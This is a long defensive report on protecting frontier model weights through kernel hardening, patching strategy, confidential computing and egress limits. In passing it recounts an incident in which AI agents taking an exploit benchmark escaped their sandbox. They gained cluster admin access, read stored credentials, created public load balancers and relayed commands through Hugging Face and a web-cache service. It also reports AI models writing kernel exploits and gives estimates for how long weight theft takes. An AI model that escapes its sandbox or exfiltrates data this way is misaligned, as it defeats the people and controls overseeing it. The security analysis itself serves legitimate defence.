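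Changing demand wastes more GPU capacity than rounding up allocations does. If customer traffic halves overnight, 200 GPUs in the inference pool sit idle while research jobs queue. The lab could lend those servers to research after removing the weights and credentials and resetting the GPUs. Taking them back in the morning is riskier, because a tenant with root access may have altered the firmware, and reinstalling the software would not undo that. A lab that lends servers this way needs a reliable way to check firmware before it reloads weights, and should never lend them to outsiders or evaluation agents.

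Ordinary research is the hardest category to place. Many research jobs load the frontier weights, for example for post-training or interpretability, but they also use outside packages and code written by AI agents. Under the rule above, these jobs belong in the pool with the weights, where researchers must submit reviewed code instead of logging in and experimenting freely. That slows them down, so a lab will be tempted to make exceptions. The lab can reduce this pressure by letting researchers develop their code on small models in the ordinary pool and move only the final run to the pool with the weights.

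The scheduler can enforce this placement day to day, but an intruder who becomes cluster administrator can change its rules. OpenAI's agents gained that level of access in July. The servers that hold weights therefore need their own cluster manager and administrator accounts. Switches should block traffic from the other pools, and the storage that holds frontier checkpoints should refuse connections from those pools, so that an intruder with root on a research node cannot reach the weights through a shared file system.

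## Hardening and patching the kernel

Separating jobs limits what an intruder gains from a kernel flaw, but every server in every pool still runs a kernel. A lab can remove kernel code that an intruder could reach, make flaws in the remaining code harder to exploit, and patch flaws quickly. The first two measures can stop even a zero-day, while patching helps only after someone has found and fixed the flaw. All three interfere with ordinary work on GPU servers.

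### Removing code an intruder could reach

The Linux kernel contains far more code than any one server needs, and an intruder can't exploit a flaw in code they can't run. There are three common ways to keep intruders from running code the server doesn't need.

Programs open files, start processes and use devices by making system calls to the kernel. A system-call filter (on Linux, usually seccomp) lets a container make only the calls on a list. Filters work less well for GPU jobs, which send most of their requests to the GPU driver through one general-purpose call. Blocking that call stops the GPU from working, but allowing it normally exposes the whole driver. Some tools researchers use to profile and debug GPU code also need calls that default filters block.

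Google has worked with the chip designer Arm to shrink the part of the GPU driver that Android apps can reach, because most exploits against Android's kernel drivers since 2021 had targeted the GPU. Google thinks this is often faster than fixing flaws one by one. Datacentre GPUs use different drivers, but a lab could apply the same idea if the manufacturer told it which driver requests the software needs to make.

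Administrators can also disable modules, the optional parts of the kernel that Linux loads on demand. A GPU server needs modules for its GPUs, fast network and shared storage, but seldom those for old network protocols. Disabling the wrong module can break a cluster. Kubernetes networking, for example, often depends on nftables, a packet filter with a history of flaws that let attackers gain root. Some code can't be disabled this way because the distribution builds it into the kernel, as Red Hat did with the component that contained Copy Fail. Bugcrowd advised administrators to patch within 24 hours if untrusted code could reach that component, and at their normal pace if they had already blocked it.

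The third way is to restrict user namespaces, which give an ordinary user administrator powers inside a private view of the system. Those powers don't extend to the rest of the machine, but they let the user reach kernel code that normally only root can use. Attackers rely on this access. Under an older version of Google's kernelCTF rules, the base reward for an exploit against the latest long-term kernel was $21,337, and Google added $20,000 if the exploit worked without user namespaces, presumably because it expected such exploits to be much harder to write.

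Banning user namespaces altogether would stop some GPU jobs from starting. Enroot, NVIDIA's tool for running containers on Slurm clusters, depends on these namespaces, and so do some sandboxes for coding agents. A lab can instead allow user namespaces only for named programs, as recent versions of Ubuntu do.

### Making flaws harder to exploit

Address randomisation loads the kernel at a different place in memory each time the machine starts, so an exploit can't assume where anything is. It adds almost no overhead and causes few problems for GPU drivers, but an attacker who learns a single address can often work out the rest. *SoK* (Hu, Ding et al., 2026) compared 51 kernel defences with 121 public exploits from 2015 onwards. All 33 exploits that reused fragments of the kernel's own code could get past address randomisation. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's root exploits for Linux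 got past it too.

Control-flow integrity is a check that, when the kernel jumps to an address held in memory, the destination is one its programmers intended. It did much better in the same comparison, where only 4 of the 70 exploits that hijacked the kernel's execution could get past it. This result probably overstates the protection, since researchers generally wrote these exploits for kernels that had address randomisation but not control-flow integrity, and so had no reason to defeat it. Control-flow integrity also does not stop exploits that only change data, such as the one for Copy Fail.

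Control-flow integrity is harder to use on GPU servers because every driver loaded into the kernel has to follow the same rules. In 2022, some users had to switch off indirect branch tracking, Intel's hardware version, to get NVIDIA's driver to work. NVIDIA has since fixed this, but a lab should still test each driver release with indirect branch tracking on. Hu and colleagues found kernel support for it enabled in only five of ten popular distributions.

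Outside drivers also undermine a defence that shuffles the layout of the kernel's data structures. A distribution has to publish its random seed so that other companies can build matching drivers, but attackers can then use the seed to work out the layout. Most distributions leave this defence off.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most of the memory errors that exploits depend on. Hu and colleagues attribute 70 percent of catalogued kernel flaws to such errors. But they left Rust out of their evaluation because few production kernels used it, and *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes the software industry's move to memory-safe code as slow. Writing new code in Rust doesn't remove flaws from existing C code, which includes most of NVIDIA's kernel driver. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as a missing permission check.

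The Kernel Self-Protection Project, which kernel maintainers started, publishes recommended settings for many of these defences, though Hu and colleagues found that its list still included two obsolete ones. A lab should compare its running kernels with the list, because distributions differ widely. In June 2025, the ten distributions that Hu and colleagues examined enabled between 17 and 38 of the 51 defences. Ubuntu enabled 28 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux enabled 33.

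Some defences work well only with settings that a training team will dislike. One of them puts the kernel's working memory in one of only 32 positions, chosen at random. An attacker can keep guessing unless the machine halts after a kernel error. Halting slows the attacker and makes each wrong guess conspicuous, but it also lets an ordinary bug stop a training run.

KernelCTF lets defenders test a new defence before they rely on it. When Google (2023) launched the programme, with rewards of up to $133,337, it said it wanted to focus on its own mitigations and the latest stable kernel. One target runs experimental defences, and Google pays only for exploits that clearly get past them. One defence tested there spreads the kernel's data across randomly chosen pools of memory, and it later became a standard kernel option. Hu and colleagues rate it effective except for large pieces of data.

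The best direct measurement of kernel hardening against AI comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they escaped in July. The researchers gave models 193 Linux kernel flaws, each with a program that triggered it, and two hours to write an exploit for each flaw. With address randomisation off and user namespaces available, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 and Mythos Preview on 12. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with address randomisation on and user namespaces restricted, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 8 and Mythos Preview on 3.

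The two settings therefore stopped about two-thirds of these exploits. Wang and colleagues changed both at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Each model also had only one attempt per flaw, and more attempts would probably have produced more successes. By October, OpenAI's pipeline was producing hundreds of root exploits against a distribution with its standard protections enabled.

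### Why publishing a fix starts a race

Attackers can compare the code before and after a fix, work out what the flaw was, and write an exploit for machines that haven't installed the update. For Linux, the fix usually appears in a public source repository before any distribution has built and tested a package for its users, so attackers can start while the lab is still waiting for its distribution's package.

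Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take skilled people weeks. WannaCry, the 2017 malware that spread through a flaw in Windows, appeared 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic of how much faster AI models are. Researchers gave several models 21 privilege-escalation flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Because Windows is closed-source, the models received the programs from before and after each fix, a rough reconstruction of the source code, and Microsoft's short public notice. They could test their work on an unpatched virtual machine.

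Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws, the first in 31 minutes and all within six hours, for about $2,200. It then produced 8 distinct exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that the longest took about 5.7 hours, and SecurityWeek reports that the model produced all eight within 18 hours. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold to the public, triggered 15 flaws but completed no exploits.

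By comparison, Xiao and colleagues estimate that Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast update service, takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Companies delay updates because a bad one can crash systems and many require downtime. But the model would have finished before any of those machines received the patch.

Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these, including one with the lowest rating, which it went on to exploit fully. A lab that uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait is relying on estimates of what human attackers would manage.

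The test was easier in some ways than a real attack. The researchers set the virtual machine to crash at the first memory error, so the model could tell when it had found the flaw, and nobody was watching for intrusions. But a lab's servers run Linux, so a real attacker could read the source code and the exact change made by a patch. A lab's own agents can also exploit unpatched kernel flaws, as OpenAI's did in July. SecurityWeek reports that CISA later added the flaw they used to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

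### Dirty Frag

In May 2026, attackers could get a working exploit for the kernel flaws known as Dirty Frag before any Linux distribution had a patch ready. The flaws had much the same effect as Copy Fail, which inspired the search that found them. According to The Record, a researcher named Kim reported them privately to Linux's maintainers on 30 April. Such reports normally stay secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, so that distributions can prepare updates together.

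*Dirty Frag Exposed* (2026), a blog post, has the most detailed account of what happened next. On 7 May, Kim sent the details to a private mailing list for distributions, with an embargo until 12 May. Within hours, someone unconnected with Kim published an exploit built by studying a fix already visible in the kernel's public networking code. The post is the only source for how the exploit was built, but its account fits how Linux developers work. Kim then published his own write-up and exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reports that the distributions' maintainers had asked him to, presumably because secrecy no longer protected anyone.

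Kim wrote at the time that no patch existed. If the blog post is right, the fix for at least one of the flaws was already public, so he must have meant that there was no patch ordinary users could install. An embargo gives little protection once the fix is visible, because anyone with a capable model can check each new kernel change for signs of a security problem.

Even a perfect patching process would not have protected a lab on 7 May, because there was no patch to install. The lab could only switch off the affected code, move untrusted jobs to machines with another boundary, or stop running those jobs. One of the flaws was in the code for ESP, which encrypts network traffic under the IPsec standard. Clusters that didn't use IPsec could switch that code off, but clusters that used it to encrypt traffic between nodes would have had to choose between losing the encryption and staying exposed.

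### Patching a busy fleet

Installing a new kernel normally requires restarting the machine. An administrator first drains the node, which means the scheduler stops sending it new jobs and waits for existing ones to finish or move. The node then restarts, goes through GPU and network checks, and rejoins the cluster.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 nodes and can patch 500 a day. The rollout takes 20 days, and half the nodes are still exposed after ten. If an attacker has an exploit within six hours of the fix, about as long as Mythos Preview's slowest exploit took, the lab will have patched 125 nodes by then. Even after 18 days, when a tenth of the nodes are still exposed, an intruder with footholds on ten random nodes has a 65 percent chance that at least one of them is unpatched.

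The next flaw may also arrive before the rollout ends. About a month after Copy Fail, VulnCheck (2026) had counted at least five similar Linux root flaws. If a fix came out every six days and the lab restarted each node every 20 days, on average about 85 percent of its nodes would be missing at least one fix.

Live patching shortens the delay in applying a fix by replacing the flawed function in a running kernel, so jobs can continue. But suppliers make live patches only for certain kernel versions, and some fixes change too much of the kernel's data to apply safely while it runs. Live patches for Linux also don't normally cover NVIDIA's driver, which has its own updates. Disabling a flawed module can be faster than live patching because it needs no new code. But a rule against loading a module doesn't remove one that is already loaded, so administrators have to unload it as well.

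The table compares the approaches for the invented fleet. For live patching, we assume the supplier takes a day to produce the patch, 9,000 nodes receive it over the following day, and the other 1,000 have to restart. For the module, we assume the lab can switch it off on 9,500 nodes within two hours, and the other 500 need it and restart first. A node-day is one node exposed for one day.

| Approach | Exposed after 1 day | Exposed after 10 days | Last node protected | Total exposure |
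|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts only | 9,500 | 5,000 | Day 20 | 100,000 node-days |
| Live patch, with restarts for 1,000 nodes | 9,500 | 0 | Day 2 | 14,500 node-days |
| Module off, with restarts for 500 nodes | 0 | 0 | Day 1 | About 650 node-days |

Switching off the kernel module that contains the flaw cuts total exposure by more than 99 percent, but only if most nodes can do without that code. The lab still has to install the fix eventually, since someone may turn the module back on. Live patching covers more kinds of flaw but leaves nearly the whole fleet exposed on the first day. A lab should therefore be able to do both, and should practise switching off a module across the fleet before it needs to.

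If 1,000 of the nodes run untrusted code, the lab can patch all of them in the first two days by restarting them before the others, which adds no downtime. Nodes that run only reviewed code can wait longer, because an intruder would first need a foothold there.

Nodes running long training jobs are the hardest to patch. One job may cover thousands of nodes, and it normally stops if any of them leaves, so its operators want to postpone restarts until the run ends, which could be months away. Suppose a run uses 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, and each interruption stops it for an hour. Draining the nodes in 20 batches would interrupt the run 20 times and waste 160,000 GPU-hours. Saving a checkpoint and restarting all the nodes together would waste 8,000. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, restarting them together reduces the cost from $480,000 to $24,000, which is small compared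 with the cost of the run.

The lab can also patch when hardware fails. Large runs stop for failures anyway, so the lab can replace the failed nodes with patched spares and restart the rest at the same time to patch them too. If the operators refuse any planned stop, they should at least accept live patches and keep outside code off the run's nodes.

### Is the kernel already lost?

A lab could decide that hardening the kernel is no longer worth the effort and assume that attackers will compromise it. Hu and colleagues judged 31 of the 51 defences to be obsolete or bypassable, and found that 23 of the 64 attack techniques they catalogued had no defence. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* asks whether open-source projects can keep up with a steady supply of verified, exploitable flaws. OpenAI's search suggests how large that supply could be.

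The defences in ExploitGym stopped two-thirds of exploits, which roughly triples what an attacker spends on each success. That increase hardly matters when an exploit costs about a thousand dollars. When deciding where to keep weights and credentials, a lab should therefore assume that the kernel will fail.

A lab still can't neglect the kernel, because virtual machines, the usual replacement for containers, depend on the host's kernel. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) describes Januscape, a flaw in KVM on both Intel and AMD processors that let an untrusted virtual machine gain root on its host. A lab that had moved its agents into virtual machines but stopped patching the hosts would have been exposed.

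Some hardening can also prevent exploits instead of just making them harder to develop. If a lab removes a kernel module from its servers, attackers can't exploit any flaw in that module there, however easily a model can find one. Hosts that run only virtual machines are the best place to remove modules, because they don't have to support researchers' programs and can run a much smaller kernel.

Stronger mitigations may also still be worthwhile. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding zero-days, compared iPhones with Google's Pixel phones after building an attack on a Pixel. It concluded that Apple's memory protections "clearly paid off" even though they are expensive and reduce performance. Pixels since the Pixel 8 have had a similar feature, which checks that a program uses only the memory meant for it, but Google left it off for most users. This evidence comes from phones,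 and many servers have processors without such a feature, but labs can ask for it when they buy new servers.

A lab with limited staff should first remove unneeded kernel code, starting with the hosts of virtual machines and the servers that hold weights. It should then ensure it can switch off a module within hours and restart any node within days, even one in the middle of a training run. Address randomisation and similar settings add so little overhead that the lab should leave them on everywhere.

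## Keeping weights unreadable to someone who controls the host

If hardening fails and an intruder gains root on a server running a frontier model, ordinary encryption won't hide the weights the server is using. Confidential computing, which relies on protections built into the processors, can keep them unreadable if the intruder has no other way to get the decryption key.

### What ordinary encryption covers

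Encryption at rest scrambles stored files, so it protects weights from someone who steals a disk or copies a checkpoint from cloud storage without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data crossing the network. Neither protects the weights of a running model, because the server has already decrypted them. An intruder with root access can read them in memory or take the key from the program that decrypted them. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it, but it is still too immature for AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs.

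Labs can still make the key harder to get. In envelope encryption, one key encrypts the weights, and a key management service holds a second key that encrypts the first. To decrypt a checkpoint, a server has to send a request to the service, which can log and deny requests. But an intruder with root has the server's credentials, so the service has to check more than credentials before it approves a request.

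### From boot to a running model

Under confidential computing, the processor keeps a program's memory unreadable to everything else on the machine, including the host's kernel and hypervisor. The program usually runs in a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The host still starts the confidential VM and carries its data, but cannot see inside. Loading a model takes five steps:

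1. The confidential VM and the GPU go through a measured boot. As software loads, the hardware records a fingerprint of it, which changes if anyone changes the software. The GPU also checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware.
2. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, agree on keys for a private channel. They need one because the host controls the link between them.
3. The processor and the GPU produce signed reports of their fingerprints. This is attestation. The GPU's signature depends on a secret key that, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses into the chip and no software ever sees.
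4. The confidential VM sends the reports to a separate key service, along with a public key that it has just generated. If the fingerprints match approved software, the service encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends it back. The host carries the message but can't open it.
5. The confidential VM fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in its protected memory and re-encrypts them for the trip to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. If the model covers several GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic between them.

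If an intruder alters the confidential VM's software before it starts, the fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. The service must also withhold the key from any confidential VM started in debug mode, because the host can inspect a VM in that mode.

The weights are still unencrypted in GPU memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's H100, explains that a GPU can't process encrypted data. The GPU protects the weights by blocking the host's access to that memory, so the protection depends on the GPU's firmware and on the confidential VM that controls the GPU.

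### Where the weight key should live

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. A cloud company's service is the most convenient and may already support checking attestation reports, but anyone who takes over the lab's cloud administrator account can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the lab's own machine avoids that risk, but the lab has to build it securely and check the reports correctly, which is difficult. The lab can also run the service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but some confidential VMs have no secure permanent storage for a key.

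If a lab keeps the decryption key for its weights in an ordinary secrets store, like the one OpenAI's agents read in July, encrypting the weights does little to stop an intruder who can read the store.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load weights. An inference server needs the key only when it starts, so this suits a stable fleet but would be awkward for a lab that starts and stops servers all day as demand changes.

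### Current hardware and the slowdown

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. Gu and colleagues could protect only one GPU at a time on their server. The newer B200 and B300 servers can protect up to eight together. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin racks, which it describes as "now in full production", extend the protection to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

The number of GPUs matters because a large model may not fit on just a few. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 183 GB of usable memory on each B200. Eight B200s hold 1,464 GB, slightly too little for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB.

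| Workload | Cost of confidential computing | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one B200, unmodified serving software | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one B200, modified software | Usually under 1% less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight B200s, long answers | About 3% less | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight B200s, short answers | About 14% less | Asad and Grunseid |
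| Inference on a B300 server | 1.0–7.5% less | NVIDIA |
| Training on eight B200s, 16-bit | 11–13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s, 8-bit | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from sending work to the GPU, which takes at least 12 microseconds longer each time, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Unmodified serving software also makes the GPU wait while each new token is sent back to the CPU, whereas the modified software does this transfer in the background.

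NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but the average loss across the 14 settings it published is about 4 percent. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so neither source is disinterested. Their inference figures agree, though, and Asad and Grunseid also published the bad results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss on the older chip too, and the larger of the two models it tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

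A lab with 50 inference servers would need two more to make up for a 3 percent loss, and 27 more to make up for a 35 percent loss. Whether a lab can afford this protection therefore depends largely on the quality of the software.

### Who offers it

Cohere, a Canadian model developer, already sells protected inference through a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that the service runs models in confidential VMs and checks them with Intel's attestation service, so that the cloud operator can't read the VMs' memory. NVIDIA lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using its Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises. In both cases the developer is protecting its weights from whoever runs the machines, which is close to protecting them from an intruder with root.

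Google Cloud has announced a preview of confidential VMs with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 card, for inference and fine-tuning. Each card has 96 GB of memory, so K3's weights would need at least 17 cards, and the service is better suited to smaller models.

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and risks. It isn't evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched its newest option, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October. It is aimed at frontier labs and lets them run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies. The lab operates the server itself, and NVIDIA says the infrastructure's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. The lab's own operating system is presumably inside it, though, so an intruder who gets root there might still be able to read the weights. A lab should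 check this with NVIDIA before relying on the product to protect against intruders as well as the infrastructure's owner.

### How an intruder could still get the weights

Confidential computing doesn't protect weights from the software that uses them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes vulnerable inference code inside the confidential VM from its scope. A customer's request might exploit a flaw in that code and give the attacker access from inside the VM, where the protection doesn't apply. The confidential VM also has its own kernel, with the same kinds of flaws as any other kernel. A lab can reduce the risk by leaving out of the VM every library and service that the model doesn't need.

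An attacker who compromises the system that builds the confidential VM's software can add malicious code before the lab approves the software. Attestation won't detect that code, because it only confirms that the server is running what the lab approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which separate parties build the software from the same source code and check that the results are identical.

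Old versions of the software cause a similar problem. When a lab patches a flaw in the confidential VM, it must configure the key service to reject the old version. Otherwise, an intruder with root on the host could start the old version, wait for it to receive the key and then exploit the flaw. If a patch takes 20 days to reach the whole fleet, the service has to accept both versions for those 20 days. The lab can shorten that period by patching inference servers first.

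NVIDIA also excludes a compromised administrator of the key service, and side channels, which reveal data indirectly through signals such as timing. Cohere's *Security Model* lists side channels as a remaining risk, along with the size and timing of requests. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, and Gu and colleagues stress that operators have to install firmware updates promptly. They also note that most of NVIDIA's design is closed, so outsiders can't easily check it. None of this protects availability, so an intruder with root can always switch the server off.

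Physical attacks are the clearest gap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that someone with physical access to a server can use it to extract keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. With the attestation keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass attestation, including NVIDIA's GPU attestation. A key service would then release the weight key to that machine.

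SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither intends to issue mitigations. Labs therefore have to deal with the problem themselves. If a key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could fool it with keys from a machine they bought. If it accepts only listed machines in the lab's own datacentres, the attacker has to get to one of those. Someone with only remote root access can't carry out the attack, but a technician at a rented datacentre might be able to, and confidential computing is supposed to protect against technicians too.

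RAND's conditions for using confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, which current hardware does not adequately provide. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for GPUs that resist tampering and control access to their own memory. Blackwell GPUs depend on the processor's protection to control that access. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so labs have to press chip makers for them well in advance.

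### Why training is harder to protect

In a large training run, GPUs normally send data to other servers by writing straight to the network card, but Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing on the B200 blocks this. The data has to go through the processors at both ends, over an encrypted channel that carries at most about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, compared with 50 gigabytes a second for a common 400-gigabit network card. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers, so the 11 to 13 percent in the table is a lower bound for a large run. Even that much extra computing would have added about $9 million to $10 million to the training cost RAND cites for GPT-4.

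Reinforcement learning would also slow down, because it keeps sending new weights to the machines that generate attempts. Filling a B200's memory through the encrypted channel takes 18 to 52 seconds at the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, compared with about 4 seconds normally. An inference server does this only once, when it starts. A new standard for connecting devices securely to a confidential VM should eventually remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid tested don't yet support it.

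Training also involves more people and more frequent code changes, and every change alters the fingerprint that the key service has to approve. Researchers rely on tools that show what the GPU is doing, but confidential computing disables these tools because they could leak protected data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not cover the design of protected training in their paper, but they mention two options. A lab can train inside a protected environment from the start, or it can harden the training servers as well as possible, encrypt the finished weights for serving, and immediately destroy the unencrypted copies. Most labs will probably have to choose the second option for now, so root access to a training server will still expose the weights.

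### Using weights without copying them

Even when the hardware protections work, staff are a risk because many of them have permission to open the weight files. RAND points out that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access to all of them. A researcher testing a model needs its answers, and one fine-tuning it can submit data and get back the name of a new model. The lab can give both of them a limited interface that supports these tasks and never returns the weights. An intruder who steals a researcher's login then gets only that interface.

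Thiergart and colleagues take this furthest. In their design, every system that reads a protected model's weights sits in a "Weight Enclave", which runs only signed code that has passed testing. Nobody can write code interactively in the enclave, but AI agents can still run research experiments outside it, in confined environments on the wider secure network.

Interpretability research is the hardest case, because it studies the numbers inside the model. An interface that returned the raw output of any layer for any input would eventually reveal that layer's weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that current hardware can't stop someone from combining individually permitted operations to leak data. A lab can run the analysis next to the weights and return only summaries, but it also has to limit how many requests one person can make.

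Some tasks will still need an exception, and a lab should require two people to approve each one. Thiergart and colleagues ask for this on critical operations that involve protected models or their keys, with at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The lab can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that each approver holds a part that is useless alone. An ordinary approval form is weaker because an administrator may be able to bypass it. The approvers also need separate devices that the cluster's administrators don't control, or one intruder could approve a request twice.

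Two people can't approve every use of the weights. On the ByteDance platform that Wan and colleagues studied, engineers re-divided checkpoints about 190 times a day. Approvers who faced that many requests would soon stop reading them. It is better to let approved software load weights automatically and reserve two-person approval for the rule changes an intruder would most want to make: accepting new software, adding a machine to the list, or exporting a readable copy.

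A lab should also keep fewer copies, since any unencrypted one makes the other protections pointless. If every copy is encrypted, the lab can retire a checkpoint by destroying its key, which also disables any copies it has forgotten. Using different keys for different copies limits what one stolen key can open and makes it easier to rekey after an intrusion, as OpenAI began to do in July. Encrypted copies are still worth guarding, because a thief can store one and wait for the key to leak.

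### One intruder, three designs

Suppose an intruder gets root on the host of one inference server. The server has eight GPUs that hold a whole model, and it can fetch the encrypted weight files from shared storage. The designs below are hypothetical.

In design A, the lab encrypts its disks and network traffic, and the model runs as an ordinary program on the host. In design B, the model runs in a confidential VM, but the host's account can also request the weight key, because someone wanted to make crash recovery easier. The host also decrypts customers' requests before passing them on. In design C, the key service gives the key only to approved software on listed machines, and two people must approve any change to that rule. Customers' requests stay encrypted until they are inside the confidential VM.

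| What the intruder can read | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in processor and GPU memory | Yes | No | No |
| Weight files in storage | Yes, with the key from memory | Yes, with the key from the service | Only in encrypted form |
| Customers' requests and the answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size and timing of requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Design B fails even though its hardware works correctly, because the intruder can bypass the protected memory by requesting the key from the service and decrypting the files from storage. A lab that checks only whether its GPUs are in confidential mode would miss this flaw.

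In design C, an intruder who uses a $1,280 kernel exploit on the host gets an encrypted file and some traffic statistics. To read the weights, they would have to compromise the approved software, the key service, two approvers or the hardware.

An intruder who breaks into the program that serves the model, instead of the host, can read the weights without root, because the program has them in memory in all three designs. This is true even in designs B and C, where the program runs inside the confidential VM. Limits on outbound traffic are then the only obstacle to copying the weights out of the cluster.

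## Limiting what leaves the cluster and stopping an intrusion

An attacker who can read a frontier model's weights still has to send out a very large file to steal them. A lab can slow the theft by limiting egress, the data that leaves a machine or cluster over the network. The delay helps only if someone notices and stops the theft before the copy is complete, so the lab has to plan its limits and alarms together.

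### How long a terabyte takes

One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed. Kimi K3's published weights, at 1.56 TB, would take about 3.5 hours at the faster speed or two weeks at the slower one.

These times assume that the thief sends one complete, uncompressed copy over a single route and uses its full capacity day and night. Ordinary traffic on the route would slow the theft, but compressing the file or using more routes can make it much faster.

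Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. Even 100 servers, each capped at 10 megabits per second, can send a combined 1 gigabit per second, which brings the time needed to steal the weights back down to 2.2 hours. The cap therefore has to apply to the cluster's total outgoing traffic. A thief can also send the weights in parts over several months, so the lab needs to track the total amount of data sent as well as the speed.

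Compression weakens the estimate further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 if they were willing to use computing power to restore it afterwards. That factor is relative to 16-bit weights, so a model already stored at 4 bits per weight would shrink less. The main tests used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, though there were signs that larger models compress better.

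Brown and colleagues also give the probability that a thief finishes unnoticed as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the defender's fixed chance of noticing the theft each day and *T* is the number of days the transfer takes. With a hypothetical daily chance of 20 percent, a thief who needs 9.3 days succeeds about 13 percent of the time. If the file is 16 times smaller, the transfer takes 14 hours and the thief succeeds 88 percent of the time.

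### Allowlists, caps and where to enforce them

An outbound allowlist names the destinations a machine may contact, and the network blocks everything else. A server that holds weights needs to reach only its storage, the key service, the monitoring system and the gateway that passes on customers' requests. If the list includes a website where anyone can open an account and upload files, a thief can send the weights there. In July, OpenAI's agents stored credentials and attack tools in a public repository on another company's platform, and passed commands through a public Hugging Face dataset. A lab that needs such a site should allow only its own account there.

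A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave, even to an approved destination. It doesn't depend on recognising stolen weights, so encrypting or disguising them doesn't help the thief. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap around their Weight Enclaves, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. The lab would set the cap low enough that stealing the model would take an attacker unacceptably long. To stay under a low cap, the lab can process results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's reasoning text from its answers or sending out averages instead of raw data.

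The standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on also calls for regular exfiltration tests. A lab could try to send a checkpoint-sized file of random data out of a weight server and see what stops it.

The host can't be trusted to enforce either control, because an intruder with root can rewrite its firewall rules. A switch or gateway with separate administrator accounts should enforce them. In a rented cloud, the network boundary is partly a set of account settings, so an intruder with stolen credentials can open a new way out without attacking a firewall. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers in that environment, and is adding controls to stop jobs and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. It also puts high-risk code behind two independent layers of network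 isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster.

Shared services with internet access can defeat all of this, as Artifactory did in July. A second OpenAI service, WebCache, had the same weakness. It was supposed to give some jobs controlled access to web pages, but in May agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and then set up a relay there. WebCache was evidently passing on uploads as well as fetching pages.

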